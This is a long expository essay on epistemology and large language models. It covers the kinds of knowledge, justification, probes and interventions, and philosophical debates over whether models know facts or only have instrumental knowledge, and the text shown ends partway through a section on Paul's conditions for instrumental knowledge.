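# Kinds of knowledge and what an AI system can be said to know

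## Kinds of knowledge, and where a language model could hold them

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, what kinds there are, and what someone needs in order to have it. For most of its history it has dealt with the knowledge of people and, occasionally, animals. In recent years philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask the same questions about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. People say that such a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, that it knows English grammar, or that it knows how to add. These claims attribute different things to the model, and each needs its own test. We can test the first with a quiz question, the second by asking the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and the third with sums it has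 not seen before.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these ascriptions is literally true. Some hold that a model can know facts in the sense in which a person does. Others grant it only the practical knowledge that goes with using an instrument reliably and well. A third view is that a model has tacit knowledge, meaning that nobody wrote the rules into it but something inside it does what the rules describe. Still others regard the model as a tool, like an encyclopedia or a calculator, that is useful to people who know things but knows nothing itself. The disagreement is partly about how the models work, but a good part of it is about what "know" means.

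### Three kinds of knowledge

Philosophers usually divide knowledge into knowledge of facts, knowledge of how to do things, and acquaintance. Someone who knows that Turin is in Italy has knowledge of a fact. This is called propositional knowledge, or knowledge-that, because a clause beginning with "that" expresses what the person knows. Someone who can play the piano or make a pie has knowledge-how. People know their mothers, friends and pets by acquaintance. These examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, which traces the modern debate about the first two kinds to Gilbert Ryle's 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*.

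All three kinds of knowledge can involve the same object. A schoolchild in Lima may know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A Paris taxi driver knows how to get there from the Gare de Lyon in the evening traffic, and a tourist who has stood underneath it knows the tower by acquaintance. The wording of a sentence does not always show which kind of knowledge it reports. "Susan knows where she is" contains no "that", yet it seems to report that Susan knows a fact. Ryle and his "intellectualist" opponents disagree about whether knowing how to do something is ultimately a matter of knowing facts.

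Bertrand Russell brought the notion of acquaintance into modern philosophy in 1910 and 1912. He used the term for a direct cognitive relation between a person and an object, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* explains. He contrasted it with knowledge by description, where a person can think of something only as whatever fits a certain phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* uses Jack the Ripper as its example. People may claim to know a good deal about him, but they can think of him only as whoever committed certain crimes.

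Russell's own standard for acquaintance was severe, and he held that a person knows even the table in front of him by description. The everyday distinction is looser, and it is the one that bears on a program trained on text. Such a program has taken in a great many descriptions of the Eiffel Tower and has never been near it. That rules out acquaintance in the everyday sense, at least for a model without a camera. It does not by itself rule out knowing facts about the tower, because the child in Lima has only descriptions to go on as well. (The child has, admittedly, seen other towers and lived in another city, and it is a real question how much that matters.)

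### What knowing a fact requires

The traditional account of knowledge-that lays down three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out in general form. Applied to the running example, they say that a person knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if, and only if,

1. the tower really is in Paris;
2. the person believes that it is there;
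3. this belief is a justified one.

The truth condition is the least controversial. Many people were sure that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election, but nobody knew it, because she lost. Truth also doesn't depend on whether anyone can check it. A tossed coin that nobody looks at has still landed on one side or the other. Language models raise no special difficulty here, because the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true whether a person or a model produces it.

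Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he does not know when Queen Elizabeth died, and offers 1603 as a guess. He is right about this and about many other questions where he thought he was guessing, so he has evidently learned these dates and not forgotten them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some reply that Albert does believe it, but doesn't realise that he knows it. Others reply that he does not know it.

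Albert's case matters for anything that answers correctly without showing much conviction, and a language model may be an example. It produces a sentence and assigns a probability to the word "Paris", but it is far from obvious that either amounts to being sure of anything. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) points to a related requirement, that knowing the capital of France takes some concept of France and of what a capital is.

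The third condition excludes lucky guesses. If William becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but not knowledge. Plato made the same point in the *Theaetetus* about a jury that a clever lawyer has talked into a verdict that happens to be correct. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Internalists say that it depends wholly on states inside the believer, such as their evidence. Externalists allow other factors to count. Process reliabilists, for example, are externalists who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. This disagreement makes a large difference for machines, since a model might have nothing that counts as evidence and still give answers by a process whose success rate anyone can measure.

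Few epistemologists today think the three conditions are enough for knowledge. Suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, and he has no idea that such robots exist. A real dog is also in the field, hidden from him. His belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, but he seems not to know that there is a dog in the field, because he is right only by luck. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in a 1963 paper, though the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described one, about a mirage, around 770.

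The obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This handles Gettier's own two cases but arguably not the case of James, who simply looked and made no inference. Philosophers have proposed many other repairs, but none has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers have stopped trying to break knowledge into components. So there is no agreed checklist to apply to a language model, and anyone who says that a model passes or fails is relying on a particular account of knowledge.

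John Hawthorne and others have suggested that "know" also has a lightweight sense, which requires only true belief. When a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who reply "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Other philosophers regard this as loose talk. A benchmark of factual questions for language models likewise counts right answers. A high score therefore shows knowledge in at most the lightweight sense, and only if giving an answer is a sign of believing it.

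### Two senses of "explicit"

Writers on the mind and writers on computers tend to mean different things by "explicit knowledge". For psychologists and philosophers, whether knowledge is explicit usually depends on what the knower can do with it. Drayson, in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, calls knowledge explicit when the person can introspect what they know and state it. Knowledge the person cannot articulate is implicit, and the standard examples are a speaker's knowledge of language and a cyclist's knowledge of how to ride a bike.

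In computing, "explicit" more often describes how knowledge is stored. An expert system is a program that answers questions by applying facts and rules that people have written into it. Budding's example is Cyc, a large hand-built collection of such facts and rules. When a user asks such a system "What is the capital of France?", it finds an entry recording that Paris is the capital of France and returns "Paris" because of that entry. The entry is a separate item that a programmer can find and read. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*. They call knowledge explicit when it is stored outside the agent that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it directly, and implicit when it exists only in the numbers inside a model.

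Knowledge can have either of these two properties without the other. A woman who says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can state what she knows, but her brain doesn't store that sentence as readable text. A billing program may contain a discount rule as a line of code and apply it to every customer, yet have no way to report the rule. A language model that answers "Paris" when someone asks where the tower stands seems more like the woman in this respect, because it states the fact without looking up a readable entry. Gao and colleagues would class the model's knowledge as implicit, and a psychologist who went by the answer might well class it as explicit, but they would not be contradicting each other. It is clearer to keep "explicit knowledge" for knowledge that its possessor can state, and to use "explicitly stored rule" where a system looks up a separate, readable item.

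It can be unclear whether someone is able to state what they know. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, discuss a punch-drunk boxer who is expert at fighting left-handed opponents but cannot give any informative description of how he does it. He can, however, swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". If that counts as stating what he knows, then much supposedly unstateable skill can be stated. If it does not count, because he needed the word "this", then some ordinary knowledge of facts cannot be stated either, such as a person's knowledge that this object, whatever it is, is partly hidden from view. Some accounts therefore treat explicitness as a matter of degree.

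### The patient H.M.

The best-known evidence that the ability to do things is separable from the ability to remember events comes from an American patient known in the medical literature as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27 and epileptic seizures had left him unable to work, the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The operation controlled the epilepsy, but it left H.M. forgetting daily events nearly as fast as they occurred, although his intellect and perception seemed intact. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that he could repeat a string of six or seven digits and carry on a conversation. He once retained a three-digit number for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously, but he forgot the whole event once his attention shifted.

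The psychologist Brenda Milner then tested whether H.M. could learn a skill. She showed him a five-pointed star with a double outline and asked him to trace it with a pencil while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. He learned the skill over ten trials and retained it very well across three days. At the end of testing, he did not remember having done the task before.

Researchers at first thought movement was a special case. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Squire reported that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed words as well as anyone, and proposed a general distinction between declarative and procedural memory. Declarative memory is conscious knowledge of facts and events. Procedural memory is knowledge that people develop gradually through practice, with little ability to report what they are learning. Two classes soon proved too few, and researchers now group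 skills with habits, conditioning, priming and several other kinds of learning under the wider label "nondeclarative". H.M. did acquire some new knowledge after his operation, so his loss was not total.

Many textbooks treat his case as proof that skill does not depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer object that H.M. received verbal instructions each time he drew the star, and that he used them. He later forgot doing so, but he had the knowledge while he was drawing. They cite a 2010 study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess. The patients improved from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each day. Someone who had to be told before every match what a tennis racket is for would not count as a skilled player. On Stanley and Krakauer's account, only "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable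 movement, carried over from one day to the next. They regard it as one ingredient of skill and knowledge of what to do as the other.

This seems right about how much the case can prove. H.M. shows that an improvement from practice can outlast the memory of practising, but not that someone can have a whole skill without knowing any facts about the activity. The case also doesn't transfer simply to machines. Scoville removed a particular piece of tissue, and it took decades of work on patients and monkeys to find out which structures in it mattered for memory. Only experiments on language models can settle whether they have anything like separate parts for facts and for procedures.

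### How the distinctions cross

Ordinary cases of knowledge do not divide neatly into two groups, with facts, statements and declarative memory in one and skills, unspoken knowledge and procedural memory in the other.

| Case | Gets it right in practice | Can state it | What the person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A touch typist who cannot say where the keys are | Yes | No | Knowledge-how, with no explicit knowledge of the layout |
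| A native speaker who rejects "the keys is on the table" and cannot give the rule | Yes | No | Implicit knowledge of something that a linguist can write down as a rule |
| A student who recites the rule for a French past participle and gets the exercises wrong | No | Yes | Explicit knowledge-that, without the knowledge-how |

The native speaker is hard to classify. Her judgement is guided by a general rule about subjects and verbs, which looks like knowledge-that, but she cannot state the rule. One might say the same of the typist, who reaches for the right keys as though he had a map of them. Stanley and Krakauer would readily credit such people with knowledge of facts, since they see no good reason why knowing something should require being able to put it into words. Others would say that a person does not know, in any ordinary sense, a rule that they cannot state and may lack the concepts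 to understand.

Explaining a skill and performing it need separate tests, because a person or a language model may be able to do one but not the other. If a model correctly explains how to carry digits in long addition, that is good evidence that it can explain long addition, but only indirect evidence of how well it will do the sums.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens. A token may be a word, but it may also be part of a word, a single letter or a punctuation mark. The model's basic operation is to take a sequence of tokens and compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

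P(next token | tokens so far; W)

W stands for the model's weights, usually many billions of numbers. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types.

Budding's example is the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer combines the numbers at each position with numbers from earlier positions, so the result at "in" can depend on "Eiffel". The other layer, a multilayer perceptron, then processes the numbers at each position, and some researchers think it adds relevant associations. After the last block, the model turns the result into probabilities, and "Paris" gets the highest. To write an essay, the program chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The intermediate numbers are called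 activations. They depend on the input, so a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about Big Ben produce different activations even though the model's weights are the same.

Training begins with roughly random weights. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the weights are adjusted slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln P(actual next token). If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if every book placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the same procedure would push the weights towards "Berlin". Later training adjusts the weights using other signals, such as example answers written by people, ratings of the model's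 own answers, or tasks whose results a computer can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and it also influences how readily the assistant says that it cannot answer.

### Probes and interventions

Because training sets the weights, the people who build a model cannot simply look up what it has learned, and good performance can mislead them. Budding describes an image classifier that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It labelled pictures of horses correctly, but it did so by detecting a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in the training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test scores did not reveal the problem. Researchers have two main instruments for learning more than test scores show.

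A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information off a model's activations. To test whether the activations carry information about where landmarks are, for example, researchers could give the model several hundred landmark names, record the activations at some layer, label each record "in France" or "not in France", and train the probe on half of them. If the probe then sorts the other half with accuracy well above chance, the information was available in the activations. However, the probe may have relied on something easier, such as whether the name looks French, and the model may never use the information that the probe extracts. Gao and colleagues use the word more loosely when they speak of probing a model with "cloze queries", sentences with a blank to fill in, which test only the model's output.

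An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's weights or activations, which researchers make to see what it causes. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located representations of particular facts inside a model and edited them. Budding explains the method with a model in which someone has replaced "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" with "The Eiffel Tower is located in Berlin". The edited model gives answers that fit the new location, such as that a person walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. A change to the weights affects every later prompt, whereas a change to the activations affects only the current run. Interventions provide evidence about causes, which a probe alone cannot. They also need controls, because any sufficiently rough change to a network will alter its output somehow. Researchers learn little about how the model represents the Eiffel Tower if the edit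 also makes it place the Colosseum in Berlin.

### Four places where a fact could be

When an AI system answers "Paris", the answer may have come from the weights, the activations, the prompt, or a data store outside the model.

Training stores its results in the model's weights, where they last until somebody trains or edits the model again. Gao and colleagues list several weaknesses of knowledge stored this way. It can be directional, so a model that answers a question correctly may fail when the question is reversed. It is hard to extract unless the fact appeared in varied wordings during pretraining, and hard to update without side effects. Activations last only as long as the computation they belong to. While the model processes a question about restaurants near the Eiffel Tower, its activations may carry the information that the place is Paris, even if the word "Paris" never appears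 in the answer.

Knowledge in the prompt is a simpler case. If a user pastes in a guidebook page, the model can take the answer from there, whether or not its weights hold anything about the tower. But long prompts are expensive, models use some parts of them more reliably than others, and their contents are lost when the session ends. This loosely resembles H.M., who could work with what was in front of him but retained none of it once his attention moved on. An outside store, such as a database, a folder of notes or a search engine, persists after the session, and people can often read it too.

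Anyone who wants to test what the weights hold must therefore keep the fact out of the prompt and turn the search engine off. They must also say what they mean by "the system". Gao and colleagues describe an AI agent as a model together with a "harness", which is the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around it. An agent that looks up the Eiffel Tower in a database can give the right answer even if its model could not have given it alone.

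Gao and colleagues would go further and move knowledge out of the models into a shared layer of records. Each record would contain a piece of content, the form in which it is stored, the conditions under which it holds, its provenance, and its status, such as how well anyone has confirmed it. For example, a record might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and give a city register as its provenance. They say they are not offering a philosophical definition. Their working definition requires information to be organised, reusable, and judged worth keeping for somebody else. It does not require the record to be true or anyone to believe it, although the fields for provenance and status partly serve the role that philosophers give to justification.

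Such a layer would bring back, in a more flexible form, the explicitly stored rules that Cyc already had. A programmer with access to Cyc can check whether it contains a rule by reading the knowledge base, and can correct a single entry without changing the rest. But building Cyc by hand took a very large investment, and it remained incomplete. A language model acquires its facts from text without anyone entering them, but they are harder to inspect. A network typically spreads what it has learned over many weights, each of which also plays a part in much else, so the weights do not correspond one to one to facts or rules. Finding out whether a language model has a particular rule therefore takes probes, interventions and a good deal of interpretation. Budding concludes that neural networks have no explicitly stored rules, and looks to Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge for something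 weaker that they could still have.

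## The view that a model can know facts in the ordinary sense

When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers "Paris". *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) takes the everyday description of this event to be literally true: ChatGPT understood the question and answered correctly because it knows that Paris is the capital of France. The paper also defends the much broader "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. Cappelen and Dever think the claim about knowledge leads to this thesis, but a reader can accept the claim without the thesis.

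### From answers to knowledge

The part of their argument that concerns knowledge is short.

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. If something can be relied on to give correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.

On this view, if a model can tell people which city the Eiffel Tower is in, how tall it is and when it opened, it knows things and has beliefs about the tower.

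Cappelen and Dever begin with what anyone can see the system do, as people do with each other. Nobody works out a theory of belief before deciding that a colleague knows the way to the station. Most writers on the subject instead begin with a theory of mind or meaning, or with the mechanics of the transformer, and then ask whether a model qualifies. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that knowledge consists in giving right answers, which are only evidence of knowledge and can mislead.

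This gives them a reply to thought experiments such as John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who understands no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Such a case shows at most that good answers are possible without understanding. Good answers can still be evidence of understanding, just as a man found standing over a corpse with a knife is a reasonable suspect even though he may be innocent. A sceptic has to identify something that knowers have, show that knowledge requires it, and show that models lack it.

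Cappelen and Dever defend the observation in step 1 by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, with a success rate they would put well over 99 per cent. Hardly anyone credits a refrigerator with thoughts, and ELIZA, an early chatbot that gave canned replies, fooled people only briefly if at all. This is the weakest part of their case, because people built up that record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Until language models came along, a habit of attributing minds to fluent talkers would have done just as well. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry and reply that readers happily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. That suggests people don't rely on bodies to identify minds, but it doesn't rule out that they rely on fluent speech.

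Their defence of step 2 is better. Suppose someone grants that the chatbot Claude has answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows what the capital is. Teachers set tests because correct answers indicate what students know, and refusing to draw the same conclusion about Claude without giving a reason looks like special pleading. Saying that Claude knows the capital is also useful, since a system that knows one capital probably knows others and is worth consulting again. A critic could reply that "this program is reliable on capitals" supports the same prediction without mentioning knowledge, but would then have to explain what knowledge adds to reliability, and epistemologists don't agree on that.

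Cappelen and Dever also do not think that a model's strange mistakes refute their view. Children invent things, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they have said, but people do not conclude from this that children have no beliefs.

### Whether a model has justification

One obvious requirement for knowledge that a model might lack is justification. A model that answers "Ulaanbaatar" when asked for the capital of Mongolia has never observed Mongolia or anything else, so it is hard to see what evidence it has for its answer.

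Cappelen and Dever first point out that ChatGPT can usually give reasons for its claims when asked. For instance, it supports the claim that the Velvet Underground influenced punk with details about the band's sound and lyrics. But a model might compose such reasons afterwards, and they seem irrelevant to a plain fact, such as that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the training text told the model this fact. A model at the start of training understands no English, so a text cannot tell it anything, and a trained model rejects some of the claims in its training data.

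They suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence for the model. They compare it with a speaker's sense of grammar. A native speaker may reject "the keys is on the table" only because it sounds wrong, but her long exposure to English makes that feeling good evidence. A model's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" also results from long exposure to language. They concede that the two kinds of training differ in ways that may matter, in which case the model might have evidence only in an extended sense.

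One weakness of the comparison is that English grammar depends on what English speakers accept, so their trained sense of what is grammatical can hardly be wrong in general, whereas the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't depend on what anyone writes. A model trained on books that all put the tower in the wrong city would be just as strongly inclined to name that city. Such books would also mislead the child in Lima. The reply therefore works best for process reliabilists, who would still have to find out how often a model's inclinations lead to true answers.

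### Interpretationism and invented names

Cappelen and Dever take no position on what belief is, but interpretationism is the theory of belief most favourable to their conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Its best-known proponents are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

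A good explanation, in this sense, is reasonably simple and predicts what the system would do across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. The desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of why an apple falls, because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. The desire for coffee is a good explanation of why a woman walks into a café, because an account of her cells would be far more complicated and predict little more about what she does. Interpretationists do not ask what the system is like inside or whether it is conscious. Their theory covers only belief, so an account of knowledge must still add truth and whatever else knowledge requires.

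Lederman and Mahowald looked for behaviour that is hard to explain without beliefs and intentions. The rival explanation is that a model passes on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the author's original did. They argue that even an entirely new sentence from a model can get its meaning from the training text in much the same way.

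Invented names are harder to explain. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", evidently Robespierre, who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably no text in the training data calls Robespierre Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from there. The hypothesis that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre would explain what it wrote and predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

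A defender of the library view can look for the necessary intentions in the people who rated the model's answers during training, its makers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a model without such ratings could probably do the task too, that makers with different purposes could build the same model, and that a random process could have generated the prompt without a user. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but it has trouble distinguishing a model's text from marks that the wind happens to make in sand. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions and that their words only seem meaningful, though people can still gain knowledge from them.

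The evidence is thin, because the Starlight case is a single example and Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can succeed at a harder task, drawing a new picture out of typed characters and naming its parts. They conclude only that anyone who places some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have beliefs. How much more depends on the person. For example, someone might give interpretationism a probability of 0.3, and think that the invented names raise the probability of model beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 if interpretationism is true and leave it at 0.1 if it is false. Their overall probability would then rise from 0.22 to 0.31.

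### Is behaviour too coarse a guide?

The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that behaviour alone is too coarse a way to distinguish what one system knows from what another knows. For example, two models might both get full marks in a quiz on the sights of Paris, one because it has memorised the answers and the other because it works them out from something like a map of the city. Judged by their answers alone, the models have the same knowledge, but they seem to know rather different things. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes the related objection that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

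An interpretationist can answer that a quiz is only a small sample of behaviour, and that the theory also considers what the two models would do in other circumstances. If each were asked for a walking route from the Eiffel Tower to an address that was not in the quiz, and then told that a bridge is closed, the memoriser would probably fail. If the two would respond alike in every possible situation, the interpretationist says that they differ in how they work but not in what they know.

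This deals with the quiz, but it raises another problem. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would converse as well as a person, yet many philosophers find it absurd to say that it believes anything. The view also faces a practical difficulty, because nobody can test a model in every possible situation. Even an interpretationist therefore has reason to welcome evidence from inside the model.

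### Reading attitudes off the computation

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes gathering such evidence by identifying a model's propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, wanting it to be there, or merely supposing that it is. Much research on the insides of models looks for concepts, for example by finding a pattern of activations that goes with the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose a user asks for a story in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin. A model that writes the story well may represent the tower as being in Berlin, but identifying its concepts alone would not reveal that this is a supposition rather than a belief.

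His long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system would take a full description of a model's computations and any relevant facts about its environment, then list the model's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. One line of his sample log for a chess player records a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. On his account, the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations would encode current judgements.

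No existing method comes close to this. Chalmers reports that probes and interventions generally handle one proposition at a time, which the researcher must choose in advance. He also reports that techniques that produce long lists of features are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate about what produced the answer.

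Cappelen and Dever raise a doubt in principle about whether findings of this kind can settle what a model thinks. Researchers may find the image that most activates some unit in a network and see that it looks like a dog's snout, but the researchers supply that label. Something about the network has to make the unit represent snouts. Chalmers looks for this in the information a state carries about the world, which a probe can test, and in how the system uses that information, which an intervention can test. If a unit responds to snouts, and altering it changes whether the network identifies a dog, the label has much stronger support than a resemblance alone would give it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

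Chalmers doesn't insist that a logged state would be a belief in the full sense. He allows for "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, and in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* he speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, but as a stipulation rather than a theory of what belief is. This lets researchers continue their work, but it doesn't support the claim that a model literally knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

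### Five definitions for language models

Computer scientists have often used a much simpler standard. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues used a cloze test, counting a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". One problem is that a model may fill this blank with "Berlin" but put "Hamburg" in a sentence that means the same. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore restates five philosophical accounts of knowledge for language models.

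They say that a model believes a proposition p if it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives. Two of the definitions require a stronger notion, which one might call coherent belief. A model coherently believes p if it believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false. The five definitions are as follows.

- True belief, after Crispin Sartwell: p is true and the model coherently believes p.
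- Justified true belief: p is true, the model believes p, and the model, or its inference to p, is at least partly interpretable, which they take to mean that it can provide a rationale. They credit this account to Robert Nozick, who is better known for a rival one.
- Sui generis knowledge, after Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge cannot be analysed into simpler parts: the model's "knowledge bank" includes p.
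- Virtuous belief, after Linda Zagzebski: p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of its belief.
- Predictive belief, after J. L. Austin: the model probably has a coherent true belief in p, and probably also in the relevant propositions that come with believing p.

Fierro and colleagues then surveyed 105 people recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half called themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. The respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and rated informal versions of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5. Virtuous belief had the most support among philosophers, 62 per cent of whom rated it 4 or 5. Among computer scientists, it tied with justified true belief at 57 per cent. The groups disagreed about true belief, which 52 per cent of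 the computer scientists accepted and 49 per cent of the philosophers rejected. Sixty per cent of the philosophers also rejected predictive belief, and both groups rejected the sui generis definition.

When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11 per cent of philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no. Among computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no, a difference of about one person in a group of about 38. More people thought that models could have knowledge in theory, including 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists. The respondents were volunteers who answered in 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in the two fields and may well be out of date.

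### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to eight wordings of the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Lyon" to two others. It correctly places the Louvre in Paris, but when a user asks whether the tower and the Louvre are in the same city, it answers "No". Suppose also that its confidence in "Paris" across all ten wordings is high enough to count as belief.

| Definition | Does the model know that the tower is in Paris? | Reason |
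|---|---|---|
| Cloze test | Yes | One correctly completed sentence is enough |
| True belief | No | Its two answers about the Louvre together imply that the tower is not in Paris |
| Justified true belief | Yes, if it has a justification | Sound reasoning, or a training document that states the fact, would do |
| Sui generis knowledge | Depends on the reading | Yes if the "bank" is whatever the model asserts; unsettled if it must be a separate component |
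| Virtuous belief | Unsettled | The answers do not reveal whether truthfulness caused the belief |
| Predictive belief | Yes, if the miss is rare | One miss in 40 relevant implications is 97.5 per cent correct, above the 95 per cent that Fierro and colleagues suggest as a threshold |

Fierro and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that it knows platypuses are mammals on the justified and predictive definitions, but not on the true-belief definition.

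The "No" for true belief is a minor concern. No person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and a tourist who is confused about the Louvre may still know where the Eiffel Tower is. By contrast, the loose reading of the sui generis definition is too permissive, because it would also count the model as knowing that the tower is in Lyon whenever it outputs that claim.

Cappelen and Dever would presumably say that this model knows where the tower is and sometimes slips. An interpretationist would want to see more of the pattern of answers. If only odd wordings produce "Lyon", a belief that the tower is in Paris, with occasional lapses, explains the answers well. If the answer changes with almost any change of wording, Chalmers suggests treating the case as what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief either way. Experiments that edit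 a model or test its consistency can help decide between these descriptions. They would not by themselves settle the matter for the philosophers who preferred virtuous belief, because a model could answer all ten wordings and the question about the Louvre correctly even if truthfulness played no part in producing its answers.

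## The view that a model has instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. They suggest that this is something like knowing how to use a television remote, which people can do without knowing that it works by sending pulses of infrared light. Similarly, a model can use next-word generation to arrive at an answer such as "Paris", whether or not it has any grasp of what a city is.

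Paul and her co-author Yildirim, a psychologist, attribute less knowledge to models than Cappelen and Dever do. They agree that a model that answers questions about Paris reliably knows something, but leave open how much of a person's knowledge of Paris the model also has.

### Prediction as an instrument

Ordinary text contains examples of many tasks, so predicting the next word is a broader skill than it sounds. The abbreviation "TL;DR" usually introduces a short summary, and a sentence printed next to its French version is an example of translation. In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues speculated that a model may need to identify the task to predict such text accurately.

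In a preprint of the same paper, Yildirim and Paul (2023) build on this idea. Suppose a prompt contains a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower. If the next words are "In summary", the model should continue with a short text in English, and if they are "In French", with a longer one in French. On their account, the model infers the task from the prompt, its activations change accordingly, and how it predicts the next word depends on both. They think this goes beyond knowing the rules and patterns of a language.

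One of their examples shows the method both working and failing. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. They then changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube". This time GPT-4 said in eight of ten answers that balancing a cube on a sphere is easier. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have treated the question as a comparison of phrases, so that what it computed was roughly

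P(next word | prompt, patterns of the language, which phrase is more plausible)

The model would judge plausibility from how often words occur together, which works for common phrases but less well for rare ones. Twenty answers from a 2023 model can't establish this and reveal little about current models, but they show what instrumental knowledge without an understanding of balance might look like.

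### Three conditions

In *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (2026), Paul develops the proposal and states conditions for it. A model instrumentally knows that p only if

1. p is true;
2. the model is in a state that guides it to answer p;
3. a reliable process produced that state.

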